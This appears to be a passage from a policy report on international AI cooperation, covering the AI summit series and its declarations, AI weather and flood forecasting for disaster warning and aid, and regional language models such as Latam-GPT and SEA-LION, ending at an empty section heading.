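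India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and made access its main subject. It organised the agenda around seven themes, or *chakras*: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers get a share of an industry dominated by American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

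The declaration attracted all three of the governments that had stayed away from an earlier one. Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations when it appeared, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later reached 92, including the United States, Britain and China. It is the widest agreement that the series has produced, and among the least demanding. Almost every initiative in it is explicitly voluntary:

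- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework to promote access to basic AI resources and support innovation that suits local needs.
- The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform where countries can find successful uses of AI elsewhere and copy them.
- The Trusted AI Commons collects tools, tests and good practice for making systems secure and reliable.
- The International Network of AI for Science Institutions is meant to let research centres pool their AI capabilities.
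- Another platform is for exchanging knowledge about AI that widens access to services and information.

There are also guiding principles on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI, with a "playbook" for each subject.

The Impact Commons could be useful at little cost. A health ministry that wants to screen for tuberculosis with AI could look up how another country did it, what it spent and what went wrong, instead of paying a consultant to find out. The charter will be harder to carry out, because chips and data centres are expensive and the declaration does not say who will pay for them or how much any country should receive. Governments mostly "take note" of these initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to act.

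It is difficult to establish what has become of the initiatives since February, partly because the declaration has no provision for reporting on them. It also sets no budget, deadline or number of countries to be helped, so even an active platform would have no agreed target to meet. Despite their faults, the Seoul commitments gave outsiders a document to look for by a set date, so several groups could count who had complied.

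Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes both the declaration and two promises made by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in work and skills, and to improve their own tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Neither promise requires a company to withhold anything, but the second could help safety as well as access, since the UN's scientific panel found that models give more unsafe answers in languages for which they had little training data.

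In the declaration's section on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text, although many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm little more than two years earlier.

### The proposal for two tracks

Velasco and colleagues anticipated this drift in a paper published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, when they knew France's plans but not the outcome. The thirty contributors included people who had studied or advised on AI policy in Britain, China, France and Canada, and two from Google DeepMind. They set out three possible scopes for the summit series.

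The summits could focus only on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, as at Bletchley. This would let participants concentrate on a few serious problems, but it might seem too negative and give too little attention to how AI could benefit people.

**Advanced AI and its opportunities.** The summits would cover the same systems but also discuss opportunities, such as using them to speed up science and giving more countries access to them. The paper cites Seoul as a precedent.

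**AI in general.** The agenda would extend to subjects not specific to the most advanced systems, such as misinformation or the future of work. This approach, which France took, would bring in more countries and companies, but the paper warned that it could draw the summits into wider arguments, such as those over social media.

The paper proposed splitting the meeting into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and its members would be chosen by criteria such as AI capability, expertise and jurisdiction over leading developers. The provisional list had sixteen members, including the United States, China, the EU, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a much wider group of countries and an agenda set by the host. Political declarations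 would focus on Track 1.

Several measures were meant to keep topics from being dropped between summits. Three successive hosts would coordinate a multi-year plan, a small permanent team would keep records, and officials would meet between summits to check on earlier promises. Countries would bid to host, and the host would be chosen two years in advance, with regions taking turns where possible.

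Parts of the plan have happened without a formal decision to adopt it. The Swiss president announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates was already set to host in 2028, which gives it about two years to prepare. But the New Delhi summit did not follow the plan's central idea. It produced one political declaration, on the subjects of Track 2, and no equivalent from a smaller group on the dangers of advanced AI.

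The paper was right about the risk of a broad agenda, and especially about the need for someone to follow up on old promises, but it was too hopeful about the great powers. Track 1 depends on the United States and China both wanting to discuss limits on advanced AI in front of their competitors, and within eight days of publication the American vice-president had dismissed much of that discussion. No arrangement of tracks can create political will, which the paper acknowledged mattered more than institutional design.

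Track 1 also raised a fairness problem, because its provisional list included no African or Latin American members, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile had all been at Bletchley. Those countries would have moved from the discussions of safety to the discussions of benefits. The objection is less serious than it was in early 2025, because the UN Dialogue now gives every country a seat. That also weakens the case for a second broad forum at the summits and strengthens the case for one that concentrates on advanced AI.

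### What weakened the safety work

The safety work of the summits themselves has clearly declined. The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report, and the Seoul summit obtained promises with a deadline. Neither Paris nor New Delhi produced a comparable new commitment on severe risks from governments or companies, and neither declaration mentioned the work on common thresholds. An overly wide agenda is the obvious explanation, but at least three other things changed at about the same time.

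American policy was one factor. It explains Washington's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and probably some of the wording at New Delhi, where the references to voluntary measures and innovation suit it well. It does not explain France's broad agenda, because the French had planned their tracks before President Trump returned to office. Washington also signed the very wide New Delhi declaration in 2026, so it seems to have objected more to the prospect of rules than to the number of subjects.

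The hosts changed as well. Britain hosted or co-hosted both summits that produced strong safety commitments, and its government had experts on the subject. Velasco and colleagues observed that each agenda largely followed the host's national priorities, and that later hosts might not have the same expertise in advanced AI. It is almost impossible to separate the effect of the host from that of the scope, because the host sets the scope, as France and India did when they organised the broad summits they wanted.

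Seoul is the most informative case because its agenda was wider than Bletchley's, yet it produced the most specific safety promise of the series. Discussing benefits too did no obvious harm while a host still cared about the risks and the subject was still advanced AI. That changed in Paris, when the agenda moved to AI in general. This fits the paper's distinction between its second and third options, but one successful summit, co-hosted by Britain, is weak evidence for a general rule.

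The third change was that technical work moved outside the summits. International work on safety has continued despite the weaker declarations, through the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. Summits of national leaders are poorly suited to technical tasks such as designing a test for biological risks. But scientists and testers cannot easily replace the political part of the work. They can report that a company's thresholds are vague, while a prime minister with a summit scheduled can ask the chief executive to have better ones by then.

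Follow-up on earlier commitments seems to have suffered most from the wide agenda. Paris was the agreed moment to ask twenty companies for their frameworks and to discuss the ministers' thresholds, but with so much else to cover, the host could give both just a sentence of acknowledgement. On a narrower agenda, that omission would have been embarrassing. Given Vance's position, though, a narrower summit seems unlikely to have produced a strong new agreement, and it might well have ended with no joint text. The summits' scope also did not cause the companies' later retreat from their pause pledges, which some of them attributed to competition. Regular government reviews would at least have made the companies explain that retreat to the people they had made the pledges to.

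### Geneva in 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the UN's second Dialogue in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The two priorities are AI's opportunities "for prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back on the agenda, though in very general terms. The office says it has deliberately left room for new developments.

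Fabiola Gianotti is in charge of preparations. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, a particle-physics laboratory that is a rare example of many countries sharing expensive scientific equipment for decades. Governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups can hold preparatory events under the name Road to Geneva. The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

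Swiss minister Albert Rösti told the UN Dialogue in July that Switzerland also wants to give developing countries a larger part in AI, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and the Swiss president has said the two countries will work together.

Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, insists in the column *Parldigi direkt* that the Geneva summit must not end with just a nice group photograph. The organisers could easily avoid that by asking the twenty companies that have agreed to the Seoul commitments to account for their frameworks, and by asking India what its access initiatives have delivered. Neither would require a new agreement, and Switzerland could put both on the programme without deciding whether the summits should be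 broad or narrow.

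## AI for disaster warning and humanitarian aid

Cooperation on using AI is furthest advanced in weather forecasting, where it runs mainly through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency through which 193 countries and territories exchange weather data. Its main campaign, Early Warnings for All, has a target and a deadline, unlike the access initiatives from New Delhi. The UN Secretary-General announced the campaign in March 2022, and it is meant to protect everyone on Earth with early-warning systems by the end of 2027. At the time of the announcement, a third of the world's people had no such protection. WMO (2023) reports that only half of countries consider their systems adequate.

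This year's El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, has made the work more urgent. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes UN agencies and aid groups using advance forecasts to prepare for floods and droughts. A forecast helps only if several other things also work, and a poor country may need outside help with each of them:

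| Step | What has to happen | What a country may need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Stations, balloons, river gauges and satellites record current conditions | Neighbours' readings, satellite data, money for stations |
| Forecast | A model turns the observations into a prediction, and a forecaster checks it | A model, global starting data, some computing power, training |
| Warning | Officials tell the people at risk, in words they understand | Alert systems, ways to reach people without a phone signal |
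| Action | People move, protect their property or receive money before the disaster | Funds that donors have agreed to release in advance |

### Weather data

Next week's weather in one country depends on today's weather thousands of kilometres away, so no government can collect all the data it needs on its own. Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) adopted a policy in 2021 that requires them to exchange a core set of observations free of charge. The WMO cannot punish a government that fails to do so, but penalties would not fill many of the gaps, which are in countries that lack working instruments.

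AI forecasting still depends on observations. AI weather models learn from decades of records, and most need up-to-date information about the atmosphere to start a forecast. Private systems also rely on public data. According to PreventionWeb, Google's flood model uses data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, and from the American agencies NASA and NOAA.

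Weather instruments can cost much more than AI forecasting. In Malawi, the UN-backed Systematic Observations Financing Facility is spending $3.8 million to repair four ground stations and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026). That is more than ten times the budget of the AI forecasting project there. Markus Repnik, who heads the fund, said well-chosen investments of this kind in Africa can cut forecast uncertainty by over 30 per cent in the regions where they matter most, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Launches K6.6 Billion Programme to Strengthen Weather Forecasts*. Rich countries' data can also become less reliable. In 2025, staff shortages led the US National Weather Service to launch fewer weather balloons, whose readings are used by forecasters everywhere.

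### Forecasts on a desktop computer

Conventional forecasting solves the equations of physics for millions of points in the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. By 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast had outperformed ECMWF's main physics-based model on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. ECMWF put its own AI model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. Later that year, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the physics-based model was still better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AI models' training data contain few or no examples of such events, which are often the deadliest.

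In weather forecasting, low cost may matter more to poor countries than a small gain in accuracy. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that some one-day forecasts in low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones, partly because conventional models need so much computing power.

Malawi has tested a low-cost AI weather model. Its weather department has worked with the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) since 2019. In April 2025 the two began a project with ECMWF to adapt Bris, a Norwegian AI model, to Malawi, according to MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi*. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) lists a budget of 245,000 Swiss francs for July 2025 to June 2026.

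The system has run at the Malawian department since February 2026. Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues report in *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box* that a ten-day forecast takes two minutes on part of a data-centre chip and 19 minutes on an Apple desktop computer. When Cyclone Jude hit southern Malawi in March 2025, a power shortage prevented the department from running its conventional model. A single desktop is much easier to keep running on a generator. Malawi has gained control over running the forecasts, but it still depends on others for the global data that Bris needs to begin each one.

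In *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, Mtilatila and Skålin, the heads of the two weather services, describe early results as comparable to those of ECMWF's own models in normal weather, but say forecasts of extremes need to improve. During heavy rain in December 2025, the model spread the rainfall over too wide an area and may have underestimated wind speeds. It also predicted temperature less accurately than its developers had first thought. The WMO's factsheet nevertheless lists better accuracy among the project's outputs, and Digital Watch's *AI to improve forecasts and early warnings worldwide* reported in October 2025 that the pilot had already improved local forecasts. The developers want more systematic evaluation, which is the safer judgement because a handful of storms is too few to show how often the model will miss one.

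Norway's most valuable contribution may be its staff. The WMO credits the project's progress to Norwegian and Malawian specialists building the system together, which leaves skills in place when the project funding ends. It also wants AI to complement human forecasters, not replace them. The Pacific Islands News Association's *'Don't switch your brain off'* (2026) takes its title from a WMO warning about AI forecasts.

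China also offers help. *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026), from the state-run China Economic Net, reports that meteorologists in Papua New Guinea used a Chinese cloud platform as Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026. The platform provided satellite images, a conventional model and an AI model called Fengqing. *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) reports that China is tailoring the system to developing countries. A cloud platform saves its users the cost of hardware, but they could lose access if their relations with the provider worsened.

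### The dispute over Google's flood forecasts

Floods are harder to forecast than rain because the water's path depends on soil, slopes, dams and how full the river already is, and because many rivers have no gauges. Google's first global model, which Nearing and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, was meant to predict floods even on ungauged rivers. It became part of a public warning platform covering more than 80 countries.

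*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the results for all 5,065 river basins in Google's study. Google had counted a forecast as correct if the predicted and actual river flows crossed their respective flood thresholds within two days of each other. Li and colleagues found this too generous, particularly because they were testing the model's same-day estimates, where a two-day error could mean announcing a flood that had already passed.

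The model's F1 score combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of floods it caught. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means many misses, many false alarms or both. When warnings had to be for the right day, the model's median score for floods of a size expected every five years fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20. When the thresholds from the real river were then applied to the model as well, it caught fewer than 6 per cent of ten-year floods, and only 7 per cent of its warnings for them were right. For hundred-year floods, 1 per cent of the warnings were right.

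Those numbers are alarming, but part of the drop is due to the strict test. It counts a forecast that is one day out as both a miss and a false alarm, although a family given a five-day warning that is off by a day could still get out. A model that always predicts river levels somewhat too low can also give useful warnings if its operators lower the threshold to match, which is why forecasters sometimes use separate thresholds. The critics accept that practice in general, but not as proof that warnings work. Their criticism is well founded for rare floods, because Google's published evidence stopped at ten-year floods, which is too little to support a claim of reliability in extreme ones.

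Google has since produced a second version. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) compares its forecasts with the first version's same-day estimates in 1,223 basins. The new version extended the period of reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges, but by only one day on rivers without them, which are common in the countries that most need help. The paper's measure, Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, compares a model's errors with those from predicting the river's average flow every day. It covers ordinary days as well as floods, so a better score does not settle the argument about extremes.

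Flash flood warnings usually depend on weather radar and detailed maps, which are largely unavailable in the Global South, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. Google instead used AI to extract records of 2.6 million past floods from news reports and trained a model on them. heise's *Groundsource* reports that, in manual checks, 60 per cent of the records had exactly the right place and time and 82 per cent were good enough to use. The model may have few floods to learn from in towns without a local newspaper.

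### Monsoon messages to Indian farmers

The largest known use of AI forecasts to help poor people began in India in 2025. Farmers who sow at the first rain can lose their seed if a dry spell follows, so they benefit from knowing when the continuous rains will start. The agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the start date to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, in five languages, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. University of Chicago researchers led the evaluation of possible models. The ministry's forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS with 125 years of Indian rainfall records.

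Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with a leading physics-based one. For forecasts of up to 15 days, most were about two days closer to the true start of the rains in central India than a guess based on the average date. Beyond 15 days, most were no better than that guess. No model was best everywhere, and the physics-based one was competitive with the AI models, so the main advantages of AI were speed, low cost and ease of adaptation.

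The average onset date is also a weak benchmark for monsoon forecasts. A farmer with a dry field in late June knows that the rains have not come, but a forecast based only on past dates ignores this. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) therefore built a statistical model of what a well-informed farmer would already expect. In one area, past dates alone gave a 9 per cent chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. Taking into account that they had not begun by then raised the chance to 42 per cent.

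The AI models could not reliably beat this better-informed farmer model several weeks ahead, and NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. The researchers therefore blended the AI forecasts with the farmer model rather than sending them out alone, giving the AI more weight where it had proved accurate. They judged the result partly by its *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the rains come and 0.49 if they don't. In tests on 2000–2024, the blend's score for the week ahead was about 15 per cent better than the farmer model's, and it kept some advantage in forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

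In 2025 the rains arrived early in the south and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20 per cent better than that of forecasts based on past dates. This was an impressive result for live forecasts, but it covers only one unusual season, when past dates were an especially poor guide.

It is much less clear how much the messages improved people's lives. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are better evidence than profits, because a cautious farmer may sensibly choose a hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. That argument holds only if farmers understood the forecast. The surveys also had no comparison group of farmers who received no message, and people may tell a government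 caller what they think the caller wants to hear. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a trial in the state of Odisha randomly assigned some areas to get voice calls as well as texts and others to get texts alone, so it can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

The best evidence on that comes from a trial of an earlier Potsdam Institute forecast, which did not use the 2025 AI system. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive the forecast, to be offered insurance or to get neither. Farmers who had expected the monsoon earlier than forecast cut the land they planted by 22 per cent. Those who had expected it later planted 21 per cent more and spent 31 per cent more on their farms. Overall, food consumption per person rose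 by 7 per cent in villages that received the forecast. The researchers found no clear gain in farm profits, perhaps because heavy floods that July destroyed some of the extra crops.

An accurate monsoon forecast can therefore make poor households better off, but it is unknown whether the AI messages did. They reached far more people but gave two to four weeks' notice instead of about forty days, leaving less time to rent land or change crops.

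### Money before the flood

Accurate forecasts help only if warnings reach the people at risk. In Madagascar, ITU counts 2.3 million people at high risk from cyclones who live beyond the reach of digital networks. Radio, sirens and volunteers still have to deliver many of the warnings. Too many warnings can also cause problems. Mtilatila and Skålin want rules to limit the number of competing sources, since villagers who get one message from a foreign app and another from their own government may believe neither.

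People who receive a warning may not have the money to act on it. In *anticipatory action*, an aid agency and its donors agree on a trigger in advance, such as a given probability that a river will pass a certain level. If the forecast reaches the trigger, the agency immediately pays families so they can buy food, move their animals or rent a boat before the water rises.

In the best-known example, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, shortly before a severe flood. Pople, Hill and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets than similar households that had not received the money. The programme had not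 chosen recipients at random, so other differences between the households could explain part of these results. Conventional flood forecasts triggered the payments, and AI was not yet part of the system.

The Bangladeshi comparison also cannot show whether people benefited from getting money early or just from getting money. In 2022, the International Rescue Committee and the research institute IFPRI tested the effect of timing in a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, paying some households before the floods peaked and others afterwards. Households paid early took more precautions and relied less on harmful ways of coping.

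AI could help most by making the trigger for payouts more reliable. If floods follow only half of all payouts, an agency makes two payouts for each flood it prepares people for. If floods followed only 7 per cent, the share of ten-year flood warnings that Li and colleagues calculated to be correct, it would make about fourteen. Cash still helps a poor family in a year without a flood, but donors who have budgeted for floods would soon run out of money. No published trial has yet shown that replacing a conventional trigger with an AI one saves more lives or income.

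### How humanitarian agencies use AI

Aid workers have taken up AI faster than their employers have. In a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, 70 per cent of some 2,500 respondents used AI at least weekly, but only 8 per cent said their organisation had integrated it widely. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Much of the use is for office work such as drafting reports, translating and summarising. The World Food Programme also uses specialised AI to estimate hunger where it has no recent survey, and other tools find damaged buildings in satellite images or predict how many people will flee a country.

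The riskiest systems help to decide who gets aid. In 2020 Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning on mobile-phone records to find poor people for emergency payments. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) calculated that this wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the geographical methods the government had considered. A complete register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. The system was a reasonable choice in a pandemic, but it could still exclude poor families whose phone use made them look richer than they were, and such families need a person they can appeal to.

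The data that aid agencies collect can also cause harm. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had collected personal details of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that the Bangladeshi government had then passed these details to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. Human Rights Watch said UNHCR had not obtained proper consent, which the agency disputed. In January 2022 the Red Cross discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding its records on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Neither case involved AI, but AI gives agencies a reason to collect more data and makes stolen data easier to search. Even predictions that don't identify individuals can do harm, because a government that learns where refugees are heading may close the border.

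No single law covers data protection in humanitarian work. European charities must obey the EU's data-protection law, while legal immunities generally shield UN agencies from national privacy rules. These agencies instead follow their own policies and joint guidance. The Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, now in its third edition, tells aid organisations to collect only what they need for a stated purpose and to assess the risks before they adopt a new technology. These are good rules, but refugees usually have no independent authority to enforce them. They are also easy to break by accident, for instance when an overworked caseworker pastes an asylum interview into a public chatbot to translate it.

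### Budget cuts and donated tools

Aid agencies are adopting AI while they lose money and staff. UN-coordinated humanitarian appeals received about $12 billion in 2025, the least in a decade, largely because the United States and other donors cut their aid. The American cuts also shut down the Famine Early Warning Systems Network for several months. The network had warned of food crises since the 1980s, and its shutdown showed how much of the world's warning capacity depended on one government. According to Geneva Solutions, the World Meteorological Organization is testing whether AI can help it do more work with fewer resources without losing public trust.

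Technology companies can fill some of the gap. Google gives its flood forecasts away, and many charities get office software and cloud computing free or at a discount. But companies can change the terms whenever they like. Microsoft ended one of its main grants of free software licences to non-profit organisations in 2025 and offered discounts instead. A charity can cope with a new bill for office software, but a flood service that has let its own forecasters go would be in serious trouble if a company withdrew its model.

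Open code reduces this risk. According to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*, Google tested the software behind its flood model with the Czech weather service and has released it so that national agencies can train their own versions and keep control of their data. Agencies still need engineers to do that, and many of the poorest agencies have none.

### What existing agencies can already do

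Countries can cooperate on AI for disaster warning through the WMO, without a new treaty or organisation. The WMO has a founding convention, nearly universal membership and rules for sharing data, and its members have agreed that AI should support existing forecasting and that poorer countries should get help with it. *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (Snell, 2026) reports that ECMWF has made a set of its forecast data free to all WMO members. Governments cooperate readily here because a neighbour's better forecasts do them no harm and its observations improve their own forecasts. The main shortage is steady money for stations, staff and early payments, which existing funds could distribute if donors gave them more.

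Flood forecasting also lacks common tests. Google and its critics reached very different conclusions about warnings on the same rivers because they disagreed about what counts as a correct warning. ITU mentions a WMO pilot study of global river forecasts that is meant to suggest shared formats and ways of checking accuracy. Companies are not WMO members and would not have to adopt these, but a weather service could refuse to pass on warnings from any model that had not been tested this way.

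The case for new binding rules is strongest for personal data. Refugees cannot easily refuse to give their fingerprints to an agency that feeds them, and they have little recourse if the agency misuses that data. A treaty would take years and have to deal with the UN's legal immunities. The governments on the agencies' boards could act sooner by requiring an independent body to hear complaints, and donors could set the same condition for their grants to charities.

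## Sharing computing power, models and language data

The AI model that Malawi's forecasters use runs on a desktop computer, but general-purpose language models need much more computing power. A government that wants one to answer farmers' questions in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, needs data-centre chips to run it and plenty of Chichewa text and speech to adapt it. Countries can get chips and language data through pooled funds, regional projects or exports. Pooled funds have so far spent very little, and regional projects have built useful models on small budgets. Exports involve far larger sums but mainly serve buyers who can pay.

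### How unequal access is

The UN's scientific panel found that most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States and China. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only a little over 30 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. Users in other countries must rent computing power from abroad.

Private investment is similarly concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, although it leaves out much of China's state funding. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* found that high-income countries, with 17 per cent of the world's people, attracted 91 per cent of venture capital for AI and produced 87 per cent of notable models.

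AI use also rises steeply with national income. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2025), a World Bank working paper, estimated that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 5 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. The estimate covers a single chatbot and is more than a year old, so the ratios between income groups are more useful than the percentages themselves. Some countries use AI heavily without leading in its development. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in late 2025, more than twice the American share.

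### Funds with large targets and small grants

Current AI, a partnership that finances AI for public use, began at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. In *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), it promised wider access to good data and investment in open-source tools. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

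The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports that the nonprofit's first grants totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of the $400 million it launched with, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Even a cautious payout of 5 per cent a year, meant to preserve the endowment, would be $20 million. The projects include data sets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous data inside Amazonian territory, and software for auditing AI systems.

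Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Others are free to build on the design. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) puts the number of people without reliable connectivity at 1.2 billion, and they can make little use of a chatbot that runs in a data centre.

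The Africa AI Fund has a target of $60 billion, twenty times that of the UN's proposed global fund. Leaders announced it in Kigali in April 2025, in a declaration that 52 countries signed. It is supposed to combine public, private and philanthropic money, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. Nine months later, the fund still existed largely on paper, and nobody had explained who would contribute or how it would prevent corruption, as News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported.

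The East African Community has since agreed to set up a regional AI fund, and the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have launched a $10 billion initiative, iAfrica reports. These figures are targets, and the organisers hope to raise part of the money from investors who will expect a return. A fund for data centres also has to settle where to build them, who will own them and who will supply the electricity. Grants for language data don't require these decisions, which may be why they have moved faster.

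### Language data and regional models

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers founded in 2019, has shown that small data sets can be very useful. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), David Adelani and colleagues assembled translated news in 16 African languages. They found that the most effective way to extend a large existing model to a new language was to train it further on a small quantity of good translations. But when members of the network later tested newer models on reasoning and general knowledge in 17 African languages, the models still did far worse than in English or French.

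The network's African Languages Hub now runs a grant programme, LINGUA Africa, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. In August 2026 it chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Each can receive up to $250,000, for a total of at most $6.5 million. The projects build data sets, models and practical applications. The number of applicants suggests that money is scarcer than people able to do the work.

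Latam-GPT, a 70-billion-parameter model for Latin America, is a more ambitious project. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated more than sixty institutions, which gathered text with permission from its owners. SpaceDaily reports that development cost only $550,000, with most of the money coming from CENIA and a regional development bank. At the launch, Chile's President Gabriel Boric made the cultural argument for the model, pointing out that AI systems have plenty of information about the siege of Calais but very little about the siege of Chillán, a battle of Chilean independence (Euronews, 2026).

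CENIA released the weights of Latam-GPT, an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1, in June 2026 without any test results, so the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo tested it independently in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. He compared it with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. On nearly 105,000 questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and people, Latam-GPT answered 39.5 per cent correctly, Llama 37.6, Gemma 31.3 and Qwen 27.1. On a smaller set of regional questions that people had reviewed, Gemma scored highest, with 67 per cent to Latam-GPT's 54.

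In a Spanish test of general knowledge and reasoning, Latam-GPT scored 46, Llama 61 and Gemma 83. Araujo suspects that the regional training caused "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but cannot confirm this without a version of the model that CENIA has not released.

The extra training on regional text added about two percentage points to Latam-GPT's lead on local facts. Llama was already well ahead of Gemma and Qwen without that text, probably because it is larger and can store more obscure facts. Araujo therefore seems to give the regional text too much credit for the lead. In a second article, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues more persuasively that the data and tests will outlast the model, since developers can use them to improve next year's best model.

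Singapore's SEA-LION project has built on several foreign models. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The project later used Alibaba's Qwen, and its newest family starts from Nvidia's Nemotron models. The team carries its data and methods from one model to the next instead of paying to build its own from scratch.

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives scores for the larger of the two new models, which has 120 billion parameters. The test adjusts scores so that random guessing earns roughly zero:

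| Language | Nvidia's original | SEA-LION version |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

These are large gains for the languages that Nvidia's model handled worst, although performance in Burmese is still too weak for a public service to rely on. The smaller model improved much less, and it scored slightly lower in Thai than the Nvidia model it was based on. AI Singapore mixed code, mathematics and reasoning into the training data to protect the model's general abilities, which may be why they did not decline as much as Latam-GPT's.

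More data alone does not fix problems with how a language model splits text into fragments, called *tokens*. Nvidia's system for splitting text produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION system did. Speakers of these languages therefore fit less text into each request, and they pay more wherever a supplier charges by the token. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's system because changing it would have meant altering other parts of the model.

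### American packages and Chinese downloads

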